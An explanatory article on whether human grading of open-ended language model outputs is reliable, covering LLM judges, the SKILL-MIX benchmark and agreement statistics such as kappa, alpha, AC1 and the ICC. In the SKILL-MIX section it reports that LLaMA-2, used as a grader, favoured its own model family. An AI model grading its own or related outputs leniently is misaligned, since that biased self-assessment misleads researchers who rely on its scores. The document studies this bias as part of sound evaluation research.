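# Is human grading of open-ended language model outputs reliable enough to report?

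## What is human grading of model outputs for, and how can disagreement between raters undermine it?

In human grading, people read what a language model has written and score how good it is. Researchers need it most for open-ended outputs, which have no single correct answer, such as summaries, health advice, stories, or explanations of a chemical synthesis. Different people often give the same open-ended text different grades. If the differences are large enough, the average score depends more on who did the grading than on the model, and researchers have to decide whether to publish the grades.

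A program can grade a numerical answer by comparing it with a stored one. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a science benchmark from OpenAI, has one set of questions in the style of the science olympiads that a program can check, because each answer is a single number, a formula or a short phrase. Its other set holds problems that would take a scientist several hours, such as explaining why chemists would build a certain conducting polymer in two stages. String matching fails on these problems because two good answers might not share a sentence, and a bad answer can contain all the right vocabulary.

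Looser forms of matching, which count how many words an output shares with a human-written reference text, have the same problem. *Beyond Text Matching* (2026), a study of evaluation in software reverse engineering, found that such metrics underrate outputs that express the reference's meaning in different words, and that they are even less reliable when the reference itself is poor. Many benchmark designers have avoided free-form answers by moving to multiple choice, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out. That paper instead proposes having a language model judge whether a free-form answer agrees with a reference answer. This works well where a reference answer exists, but a story or a piece of advice has none. The researchers also had to collect human grades to compare the method with before they could show that it worked.

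For the rest, a person or a model has to read the text. Graders usually work from a rubric, a list of written criteria by which an item (one model output to be graded) earns points. Experts wrote a 10-point rubric for every research problem in FrontierScience, and an answer with at least seven points counts as a success. Either a human rater or an automated grader can apply such a rubric. An automated grader, which many papers call an LLM judge, is a second language model that receives the question, the answer and the rubric in its prompt and returns the points. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the grader so that they would not need human experts for every run. A rubric leaves less to judgment, but the grader still has to decide whether a given paragraph "correctly explains" a mechanism or only mentions it.

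### Three uses of a human grade

The oldest use of human grading is to produce a paper's published results. Raters grade outputs from each system (a model or version of a model under evaluation), and the paper reports the averages. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a review of how language researchers run human evaluations, that researchers still regard this as the gold standard, especially in areas such as medicine and law. Disagreement between raters directly distorts these averages. Raters differ in severity, meaning that some consistently grade lower or higher than others, so a system looks worse than it is if its outputs happen to go to a severe rater. With two or three raters, replacing one can move the average by more than the gap between two systems.

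Human grades are also used to check automated graders. The automated grader scores every item, people grade a small sample of the same items (a spot-check), and the researchers compare the two. *Ask or Answer* (2026), on how chatbots should respond to health misinformation, is a typical recent case. Three doctoral students in health informatics graded 100 sampled responses, and the researchers used the mean of their grades as the human verdict. The automated grader ranked the responses in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The students agreed least on how well a response was grounded in the particular user's situation, and the automated grader also matched them worst on this quality. The automated grader may be bad at judging it, or the students' mean grade may be too noisy for any grader to match.

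A third, newer use is to correct automated grades. An automated grader scores every item, people score a random sample of them, and a statistical formula combines the two sets of grades into one estimate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) develops such a design, in which automated grades supplement human grades rather than replace them, and derives how many of each a study needs. Disagreement between raters makes the human grades more scattered, so a study needs more of them to correct the automated average with any precision.

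The balance among these uses has shifted quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 conference papers on generated text from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 used automated graders, compared with 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an automated grader against people. In a separate count of papers on long texts at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Mei and colleagues found that the share using human evaluation also fell, from 66% in 2023 (192 of 289) to 44% in 2025 (351 of 806).

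So there are fewer human grades, and more automated grades that depend on them. The human grading is also often poorly documented. In the papers that Mei and colleagues analysed, only about half included guidelines for the raters or justified the qualities they rated, and hardly any reported statistical confidence. Researchers are still working out how disagreement between raters affects comparisons of automated graders with humans. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (November 2026) examines how an automated grader's apparent performance relative to humans changes between items on which raters agree and items on which they don't.

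### The SKILL-MIX case

Few papers report that their human grades were too inconsistent to use. One exception is *Skill-Mix*, which Yu, Kaur and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind released in October 2023. The models it tested are now outdated, but researchers still have to decide whether human grades are consistent enough to use.

SKILL-MIX tests whether a model can combine skills that it has probably met only separately. It uses a list of 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring or self-serving bias, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing, duelling or beekeeping. For each trial, a program picks k skills and one topic at random, and the model must write at most k − 1 sentences on that topic that show all k skills. Because the number of combinations grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of skills, a model is very unlikely to have seen most of them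 in training, and raising k makes the test harder. When the authors tried it themselves with k = 4, they needed more than seven minutes per question on average.

A text meant to illustrate k skills can earn k + 3 points: one for each skill it illustrates correctly, and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the length limit. The paper's worked example asks for two sentences about sewing that show a metaphor, a red herring and modus ponens (the argument "if P then Q; P; hence Q"). The model answered with a sentence that likened needles to piano keys and stitches to notes, then asked whether the early bird sounds like Mozart. The automated grader gave nothing for modus ponens, half a point for topic and full points for the rest, for a total of 4.5 out of 6. Two careful people could easily disagree about the modus ponens and topic points. The text contains an "if … then"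 but never completes the argument. The bird is off topic, but a red herring is supposed to be irrelevant.

Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 and Meta's openly available LLaMA-2-70B-Chat as automated graders. They tuned the grading prompt on about 20 texts, adding definitions of the skills, and used a script to add up the points because the graders made arithmetic mistakes. Each tested system wrote three texts for every combination of skills and topic. The grader scored each text three times, and a majority vote decided each point. Yu and colleagues then spot-checked the grades.

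They also tested human grading. Five volunteers, all doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers in language processing, graded five texts that GPT-4 had written at k = 4, using the same grading prompt as the automated graders. Each text had seven points to grade, for a total of 35. The five raters' grades for each point had an average standard deviation of 0.261. The average distance between an automated grade and the mean human grade for the same point was 0.257 for GPT-4 and 0.268 for LLaMA-2.

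Each point is scored from 0 to 1, so the standard deviation among five raters is zero when they agree and about 0.55 when they disagree as much as possible. An average standard deviation of 0.261 therefore means that they differed on at least 17 of the 35 points, even though they were specialists working from written definitions. The human raters tended to be stricter than the automated graders about whether a text made sense, a point that the automated graders awarded to more than 90% of the texts. The authors suspected that the texts read oddly because the model had usually shortened a first attempt.

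Yu and colleagues concluded from the three averages that GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 were reasonable graders compared to humans. The first average is a spread among individuals and the other two are distances from a mean, so the comparison needs more argument than the paper gives it. The paper nonetheless uses an automated grader for every score in its results tables. It gives the human test one paragraph in the main text and puts the figures in an appendix. The conclusion states that human evaluations were "sought but found to have significant variance". Cost was not the stated reason, since Yu and colleagues write in the introduction that human grading is affordable because a few hundred runs suffice. They planned to reduce the variance in the next run with better rubrics and guidance, and thought that raters might need significant training before they could agree on how to apply a rubric. The version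 of *Skill-Mix* that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) kept the test, the figures and the conclusion.

Without the human grades, the results still depended on the choice of grader. The table gives the percentage of skill combinations at k = 4 for which at least one of a system's three texts earned full marks.

| System that wrote the texts | Graded by GPT-4 | Graded by LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
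|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 | 33 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 0 | 40 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 2 | 33 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0 | 3 |

The right-hand column is based on 30 combinations and the left-hand one on 100, so small differences mean little, but some differences are large. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat never earned full marks when GPT-4 graded it, but earned them 40% of the time when it graded itself, which put it ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo. Part of this is because LLaMA-2 was the more lenient grader in almost every case, but it also favoured its own family. By the share of skills credited, GPT-4 placed Mistral-7B-Instruct slightly above LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, while LLaMA-2 placed LLaMA-2-7B-Chat far ahead. Yu and colleagues saw a similar but weaker bias within the GPT family. They therefore advised keeping human spot-checks, even though their human graders'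 marks had varied too much to publish. They added that spot-checks become easier and more accurate when the automated grader has a rubric and must explain its grades.

A follow-up that shared several authors with the original, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), trained small models on texts by GPT-4 and scored the results with the SKILL-MIX rubric, again by majority vote over three gradings by GPT-4. To check whether GPT-4 favoured models trained on its own writing, Zhao and colleagues had another company's model, Claude 3 Opus, grade the texts again. Claude gave the trained version of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat full marks on 57% of combinations at k = 3, against 33% from GPT-4. The untrained version scored 7% and 2% respectively, so both graders found a large improvement. This is good evidence against that bias, but it cannot show that either grader's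 standard matches a human one. The only human checks Zhao and colleagues mention are spot checks to make sure that the texts made sense to people, and they give no figures for these.

### Reliability and validity

Complaints about human grading tend to mix up two problems, poor validity and poor reliability, which have different remedies. Grades are valid if they measure the quality they are meant to measure, and Truong and Koyejo (2026) open their Stanford textbook, *AI Measurement Science*, with validity. Grades are reliable if they are consistent. A later chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it reliable but inaccurate. If its readings jumped about at random, it would be unreliable and useless for measurement.

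For grades, reliability has an exact meaning. It is the share of the variance in grades that reflects real differences between items:

reliability = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance from raters + noise)

The textbook puts differences between systems in the numerator, but the ratio works the same way for differences between items. Suppose real differences between items contribute a variance of 0.3, and raters and noise together contribute 0.1. Reliability is then 0.75. If the same raters grade items of nearly equal quality, so that the variance between items falls to 0.05, reliability drops to 0.33, even though the raters are no worse. (Agreement coefficients such as kappa, which summarise how often raters agree, are related to this ratio but not identical to it.) The SKILL-MIX appendix reports how much the raters differed but not how much the texts did, so reliability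 cannot be calculated from its figures. All five texts came from GPT-4, the strongest system in the study, and may well have been close in quality.

Validity requires a different kind of evidence. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) divides it into questions such as whether an evaluation measures the intended ability and whether its results carry over to other settings. This first question arose with SKILL-MIX, when Yu and colleagues noticed that some systems named the skill they were supposed to illustrate, which people rarely do in natural writing. When they withheld the point for any skill a text mentioned by name, GPT-3.5-turbo's rate of full marks at k = 3 fell from 20% to 10%, while GPT-4's fell only from 68% to 63%. Raters who all awarded those points would have agreed perfectly and still overrated GPT-3.5-turbo.

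SKILL-MIX proposes better rubrics and training, which mainly improve reliability. They improve validity only if the rubric measures the right thing. Automated graders make poor validity easier to overlook, because a model can repeat the same mistaken grade every time. LLaMA-2 consistently favored its own model family, so grading each text three times did not expose the bias. Comparison with a second grader revealed it.

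## How is agreement between raters measured, and what can the numbers hide?

Studies of human grading usually summarize how well the raters agreed in one number, such as a kappa of 0.6. Researchers can choose from several such coefficients, which can give very different results. The same set of grades can produce 0.44 on one common coefficient and 0.88 on another, even when both are calculated correctly.

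### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same grade. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two raters who pass or fail items by tossing a coin will agree on about half of them. If each passes 90% of items at random, they will agree on about 82%, because both pass an item 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

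Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For pass/fail grades, chance agreement is the product of the two raters' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates, as in the 82% above. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often. The basic version is for two raters and unordered categories. Weighted kappa suits ordered scales because it treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Fleiss's kappa covers three or more raters by averaging agreement over all pairs of raters and calculating chance agreement from everyone's pooled grades.

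### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two grades of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two grades in the whole data set, whichever items they belong to. For categories, the difference is 0 if the grades match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scales, it is the squared distance between the grades, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

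*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people make yes/no judgments of ten items and agree on six. Of their 20 judgments, 14 are "no" and 6 are "yes", so two judgments picked at random would differ 44% of the time. The two people differ 40% of the time, so alpha, which compares these two rates, is only 0.095. In another example, four people grade 12 items from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.74 if the grades are treated as categories and 0.85 if they are treated as numbers, because most of the disagreements are by a single point.

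Alpha works for any number of raters and can be calculated when grades are missing, so it suits model evaluation, where each rater often grades only some of the items.

### The intraclass correlation

For numerical grades, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It treats each grade as an overall average plus three deviations: one for the item's quality, one for the rater's severity, and one for noise. If I, R and N are the variances of these three parts, the main versions are:

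| Version | Absolute agreement | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a single rater's grade | I ÷ (I + R + N) | I ÷ (I + N) |
| Reliability of the mean of k raters | I ÷ (I + (R + N)/k) | I ÷ (I + N/k) |

The top left version is the reliability ratio from the previous section. The consistency versions leave out differences in severity between raters. If the items' quality has a variance of 1 and one rater always gives one point less than the other, consistency is 1, but absolute agreement is about 0.67.

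*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychology paper, explains when the difference between consistency and absolute agreement matters. If researchers only want to rank items by their average ratings, consistency may be enough. If they compare ratings with a fixed threshold, they need absolute agreement. SKILL-MIX, which counts texts with full marks, and FrontierScience, which has a pass mark of seven points, both use thresholds. Even for a ranking, consistency is only enough if the same raters grade every system, because otherwise one system may score lower just because its rater was more severe.

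Averaging across raters makes an even bigger difference. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers assessed medical guidelines, and the ICC was 0.73 for a single reviewer but 0.91 for the mean of all four. The gap was wider in *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, where one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The single-rater ICC was 0.31, which is poor, and the averaged ICC was 0.99 (in the consistency version). Both figures are correct, but the higher one doesn't apply to a study with one rater per item. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms of the ICC, so "an ICC of 0.8" means very little unless the paper names the form.

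| Measure | Suitable grades | Raters | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two, or all pairs | Includes agreement by luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories; ordered scales if weighted | Two | Falls when most grades are the same |
| Fleiss's kappa | Categories | Two or more | Falls when most grades are the same |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or numbers | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Falls when most grades are the same |
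| Intraclass correlation | Numbers | Two or more | Falls when items are alike; differs greatly between versions |

### When nearly everything passes

Suppose two raters grade 100 outputs as pass or fail and agree on 90 of them. If each rater passes 50 outputs, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. If each passes 90, chance agreement is 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. Kappa is lower in the second case even though the raters agree just as often, which statisticians call the kappa paradox, or the prevalence problem.

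The result looks less paradoxical once the failed outputs are counted. When each rater in a pair passes 90 of 100 outputs, both fail the same 5, and only one rater fails each of another 10. They therefore agree on a third of the 15 outputs that either rater failed. When each rater passes 50, they agree on 45 of the 55 that either failed. If the aim is to find bad outputs, the first pair is much worse at it.

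The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be even larger in real evaluations. Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, hired three freelancers to judge 30 stories that a model had pieced together mostly from passages of human-written books. The freelancers judged the stories relevant to their prompts 92% of the time. Raw agreement was 0.92, but Fleiss's kappa was 0.04. The paper defines raw agreement as two of the three raters agreeing, which always happens with a yes/no question, so the 0.92 is presumably the share of judgments that matched the majority. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, two annotators rated the form of the summaries. They gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. Kappa was 0.91 for another measure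 in the same study, a count whose values were well spread.

Some researchers therefore use other coefficients, such as prevalence-adjusted kappa, which sets chance agreement for pass/fail grades at one half. That makes it 2 × observed agreement − 1, which is 0.80 for both pairs of raters above. As *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes, it depends only on the observed agreement, so it is percent agreement on a different scale.

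The more popular alternative is AC1, and *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) makes the fullest case for it. Gwet argues that raters agree by luck only when at least one of them is guessing. He treats a guess as a coin toss, so a lot of guessing would push the grades towards an even split. If 90% of the grades are passes, there can't have been much guessing. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but it calculates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average pass rate. A version for ordered scales is called AC2.

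| | Each rater passes 50 of 100 | Each rater passes 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

AC1 and AC2 are now common in evaluations of language models. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses AC1 for physicians' ratings, and *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, uses AC2 because its quality ratings cluster near the top of a five-point scale. Both cite the kappa paradox as the reason.

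Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 can greatly overstate agreement between raters. They point out that its term for chance agreement, 2 × p × (1 − p), is an odd choice because it is how often two independent raters would be expected to *disagree*. The term shrinks as grades become more lopsided, so AC1 goes up as agreement by luck becomes more likely. In their worst case, two raters each pass 90% of items and never fail the same one, so they agree on 80%, the lowest figure possible with those pass rates. Kappa is then −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76. By the same formula, two raters who passed 90% of items at random, without reading them, could expect an AC1 of 0.78.

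Gwet would reply that real raters don't behave like this, since he assumes that they guess only on some items and that their guesses split evenly. That is a strong assumption for model outputs, because a rater who is unsure about a fluent, confident answer may well pass it by default. Vach and Gerke have the better argument when the purpose is to tell good outputs from bad ones. A low kappa with high percent agreement doesn't prove that the raters were careless, but a high AC1 doesn't show that they can recognise a bad answer either. *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents, sensibly reports exact agreement, kappa and Gwet's coefficient together. The number of outputs that both raters failed would be even more informative.

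### When the items are all about equally good

The reliability ratio and alpha both fall when the items are alike, however careful the raters are. Lopsided pass/fail grades are one instance of this problem.

Krippendorff's alpha can change even when raters disagree just as often and by the same amount, because it also depends on how widely the grades are spread. For example, two raters using a five-point scale might give the same grade to half of a large set of items and differ by one point on the other half, so the average squared difference is 0.5. If their grades are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the average squared difference between two grades picked at random is 4, and alpha is 1 − 0.5/4, or about 0.88. If all the items are good and the grades are an even mix of 4s and 5s, the average squared difference between two random grades is only 0.5, and alpha is 1 − 0.5/0.5, or 0.

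An alpha of 0 here still means that these grades can't show which items are better, but it doesn't mean that the raters need more training. Nor does a higher alpha necessarily mean that the raters are better, because a researcher can raise it by adding a few very bad outputs to the sample, without the raters getting any better at separating the good ones.

Some studies avoid the problem with an index that ignores differences between items. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two people grade each of 8,617 texts on four qualities. The average grade was 4.33 out of 5. They report agreement of 0.84 on an index that compares the variance among an item's grades with the largest variance the scale allows. This index doesn't fall when all the texts are good, but two raters who gave 4s and 5s at random would also score very high on it, so it has much the same weakness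 as AC1. Reporting the spread of an item's grades in points, alongside alpha or the ICC, would let readers see whether a low coefficient comes from noisy raters or from similar items.

### Single words, whole outputs and whole systems

Agreement also depends on what the researchers compare. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, tested systems that turn structured data, such as weather records or phone specifications, into text. Three researchers from the project marked and classified the errors in 240 outputs, 60 from each of four systems. Song and colleagues then calculated alpha at several levels:

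| What the raters had to agree on | All errors | Incorrect facts | Misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words are wrong (tokens, meaning words or parts of words) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| How many errors an output has | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| How many errors a system makes on average | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.07 |

Part of the low figure for words is due to trivial differences. If one rater marks "5000 mAh" and another marks "Li-Ion 5000 mAh", they have found the same error but disagree about a word. At the level of systems, differences of this kind largely cancel out over 60 outputs. (The figures are not strictly comparable, since the word-level alpha treats grades as categories and the other two treat them as numbers.)

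The 0.90 is also partly due to the choice of systems, which differed widely in quality. On ice hockey summaries, for example, the raters found an average of 0.22 errors per output for the best system and 4.47 for the worst. Raters could agree about a gap that large and still disagree about two systems of similar quality.

Song and colleagues conclude that the disagreements over single words and misleading statements do not undermine their ranking of the systems. For total errors this is reasonable. But averaging did not improve agreement on misleading statements, where alpha stayed around zero at every level. Either the raters had different ideas of what is misleading or the systems hardly differed in how misleading they were. Either way, the grades can't support a claim about which system misleads readers most. Anyone using the grades for individual outputs, say to check an automated grader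 item by item, should go by the 0.58 rather than the 0.90.

### Pooling several criteria

Rubrics often have several dimensions, and papers often report one coefficient for all of them. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five experts grade 30 answers from ChatInvent, an assistant that chemists at AstraZeneca use. Fleiss's kappa was 0.63 for completeness, but only between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevancy, structural clarity and keeping to the assistant's intended scope. When Granqvist and colleagues pooled all the grades into one list, kappa was 0.54, although the average of the four separate values is about 0.3.

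They explain that differences between the dimensions raise the pooled figure. In an invented example, two raters grade 100 answers on an easy criterion and a hard one. Each rater independently passes a random 90% of the answers on the easy criterion and a random 10% on the hard one. Kappa is 0 for each criterion because the raters choose at random. When the two criteria are pooled, the raters agree 82% of the time. Their overall pass rate is 50%, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.64. This higher kappa reflects only their agreement that one criterion is harder than the other. A pooled coefficient for SKILL-MIX could be inflated in the same way, since some of its points are much easier to earn than others.

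The separate figures also help show where raters disagree. On scope, the five experts each marked between 1 and 13 of the 30 answers as "below target", so they had evidently read the rubric differently. Granqvist and colleagues add that weighted kappa isn't well suited to this dimension. Its labels are "below target", "on target" and "above target", and both the first and last are failures, so they don't form a scale from bad to good.

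Each expert also graded five of the questions twice. The experts matched their own earlier grades 82% of the time. Their weighted kappa over all dimensions was 0.69, compared with 0.59 between different experts. Five questions are very few, but this suggests that a good part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone read the rubric the same way.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The most widely quoted standards come from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 labelled agreement "slight" for kappa up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

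Krippendorff's standards are stricter. They come from content analysis, in which researchers sort material such as news articles into categories and draw conclusions from the counts. ATLAS.ti's software manual *Sample Size and Decision Rules* summarises his 2019 advice as rejecting data with an alpha below 0.667, regarding 0.800 or more as reliable in most cases, and requiring a higher alpha if someone's life could depend on the result. Many medical papers call ICC values below 0.50 poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good and anything higher excellent.

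These standards contradict one another. In the drug-discovery study, the experts' agreement on completeness was 0.63, which is "substantial" by Landis and Koch's standard, but Krippendorff would reject the data. (His standard is for alpha, but Fleiss's kappa is almost identical to alpha for categories with no missing grades.) Authors can also change the label by changing the coefficient. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, three raters judged whether patients had needed a urinary catheter. Depending on which raters were compared, kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 and AC1 from 0.89 to 0.93, so switching from kappa to AC1 moved every comparison from "substantial" to "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, because they were designed for kappa and AC1 is nearly always higher.

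Even a well-chosen cut-off can't settle whether an average score is reliable enough to report. In *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* (Ispir, Aslan and Akay, 2026), three dental specialists graded four chatbots' answers to 33 patient questions. For overall quality, the ICC was 0.35 for the three-rater mean, or about 0.15 for a single rater. Both values are poor by any standard, yet Gemini and DeepSeek scored significantly higher than Grok.

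The two results are compatible. The ICC describes how well the grades separate one answer from another, while the chatbot comparison uses averages over 33 answers each, in which much of the noise cancels out. Averaging doesn't remove any taste that these three specialists share, and Ispir and colleagues rightly present the differences as tendencies rather than proof that one chatbot is better. The precision of an average depends on the number of items, the number of raters and how much the raters disagree. A study needs more precision when the gap between the systems is smaller. Even raters with an ICC of 0.9 may be unable to separate two nearly equal chatbots on ten answers each.

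## How much do raters disagree in practice?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, agreement between human raters ranged from no better than chance to almost perfect. Much of this variation comes from what the raters had to judge. They agree well on whether an answer contains the right calculation, less well on whether it applies a medical rule correctly to a patient, and sometimes hardly at all on whether it is clear. Study design can affect agreement just as much, so an agreement coefficient means little unless readers know the task, the raters and the scale.

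### Checking an answer against criteria or a key

The most detailed figures come from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) (a different group from the one that followed up SKILL-MIX). In this benchmark, a model interprets a patient's laboratory report and is scored on whether its response meets each criterion on a list. Three senior physicians in China, none of whom had helped to write the criteria, each made 1,296 judgments of one model's responses to 159 reports. The researchers compared each physician's judgments with those of the other two, and a fourth physician decided wherever those two disagreed.

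Kappa averaged 0.81 over all criteria, but it depended heavily on the kind of criterion. It was 0.92 for calculations, such as an index of liver fibrosis, and 0.86 for spotting specific dangerous errors. It was 0.74 for evidence matching, where the response has to state the relevant medical rule and name a source for it. It was 0.62 both for recommendations about what to do next and for evidence application, where the physician decides whether the response applied the rule correctly to the patient.

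The low kappa for evidence application reflects more frequent disagreement rather than the kappa paradox, since the physicians judged roughly half of these criteria to be met. On average, a physician matched the reference on 80% of these criteria, compared with 94% for evidence matching. Much of the disagreement came from one physician, whose kappa for evidence application was 0.48, while the other two each had 0.69.

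In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to judge each answer as a whole. Five models filled in the gaps in German medical flashcards without seeing any answer options. Ten physicians then marked the answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained. They had written guidelines and could see the flashcard's own answer, but they did not discuss cases or practise together beforehand.

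Pairs of physicians grading with an answer key gave the same verdict 84% of the time on average, and the mean kappa over all 45 pairs was 0.61. Raw agreement ranged from 80% to 89% depending on which model had written the answers, though higher agreement did not always mean higher kappa. The physicians agreed on 89% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B and 83% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was 0.62 for the small model and 0.66 for the large one. Agreement by chance was high for the small model because only about 14% of its answers were correct.

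These figures leave out abstentions, so they cover only physicians who felt able to judge and may slightly overstate agreement. Across the full benchmark of 3,800 questions, the median physician abstained on about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest.

The physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard. Alpha for these ratings was only 0.21, compared with 0.60 for correctness. The physicians had no key for difficulty. A question that seems easy to one specialist may be hard for another, so some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between the doctors rather than careless rating.

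### Scoring clinical reasoning

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAND-ROUNDS, a released collection of 9,217 scores from seven studies in which physicians graded answers from clinicians and AI models. For five tasks, it compares the scores different physicians gave the same answer.

Two scores counted as agreeing if they were within one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or within 10% of the maximum on longer scales. By this measure, agreement was 92% for lists of possible diagnoses in published puzzle cases, but only 67% for written diagnostic reasoning, which physicians scored with a 19-point rubric. Measured by weighted kappa, however, agreement was higher for the diagnostic reasoning (0.92) than for the diagnosis lists (0.68).

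Both measures are correct. On the 19-point rubric, two scores counted as agreeing if they were within 1.9 points, and a third of the pairs were not. But weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements lightly, and a value of 0.92 implies that the answers varied widely in quality and that the physicians ranked them similarly. For the diagnosis lists, a tolerance of one point is generous because the scale has only five values (0, 2, 3, 4 and 5). Most lists also scored near the top, which raises raw agreement and lowers kappa.

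The other three tasks show the same mixture:

- For diagnoses in emergency cases, which use the 0 to 5 scale, agreement was 88% and weighted kappa 0.66.
- For the quality of consultation notes, which use a 10-point rubric, agreement was 77% and weighted kappa 0.83.
- For decisions about managing a patient, agreement was 95% and weighted kappa 0.90, although the 95% compares total scores for a case and the 0.90 compares scores for single questions.

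Only 11 physicians did all of this scoring. Buckley and colleagues warn that a different panel might not reproduce a small panel's results. Agreement within a panel doesn't rule this out, because doctors who trained or work together may share habits that outsiders don't.

### Grading legal answers

Lawyers have measured disagreement between graders for much longer than AI researchers have. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal writing, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same student essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the mean of all 17. In a German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 mock exams on an 18-point scale, and the highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by 6.47 points on average. This gap grows with the number of graders, so it overstates how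 much two graders typically differ. If the grades follow a bell curve, two graders picked at random would differ by about two points.

These were student exams, but newer studies of model answers have not found much better agreement. Nagl reports a weighted kappa of 0.49 among three experts for LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams. For BenGER, which uses German case solutions written by people and models, the single-rater ICC was 0.63. In Legal Research Bench, attorneys who applied yes/no criteria to models' legal research had a kappa of 0.64.

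In a Thai study, examiners agreed much more when a written standard covered the case. Three examiners used an official eight-tier scale to grade bar-exam essays written by people and models. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.36 overall, but 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit. Where the regulation didn't cover the case, one examiner could defend a reading that the other two rejected.

Some of the higher figures in the review should be interpreted cautiously. A correlation of 0.93 between graders of Korean bar-exam answers covers only the easy questions. Correlations also don't capture differences in how severely graders mark, so two graders whose scores correlate perfectly may still pass different candidates. Seven of the 19 evaluations of automated graders in Nagl's main comparison do not report how reliable the human grades were, even though most of those seven measured the automated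 grader against people.

### Rating clarity, completeness and other broad qualities

*Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025) reports the lowest agreement. Five models answered questions about the annual reports of large US technology companies, for example how strong a company's competitive position is. Five annotators graded the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. Alpha for clarity ranged from −0.07 to 0.11 across models, and alpha did not exceed 0.13 for any criterion on any model. The single-rater ICCs were just as low.

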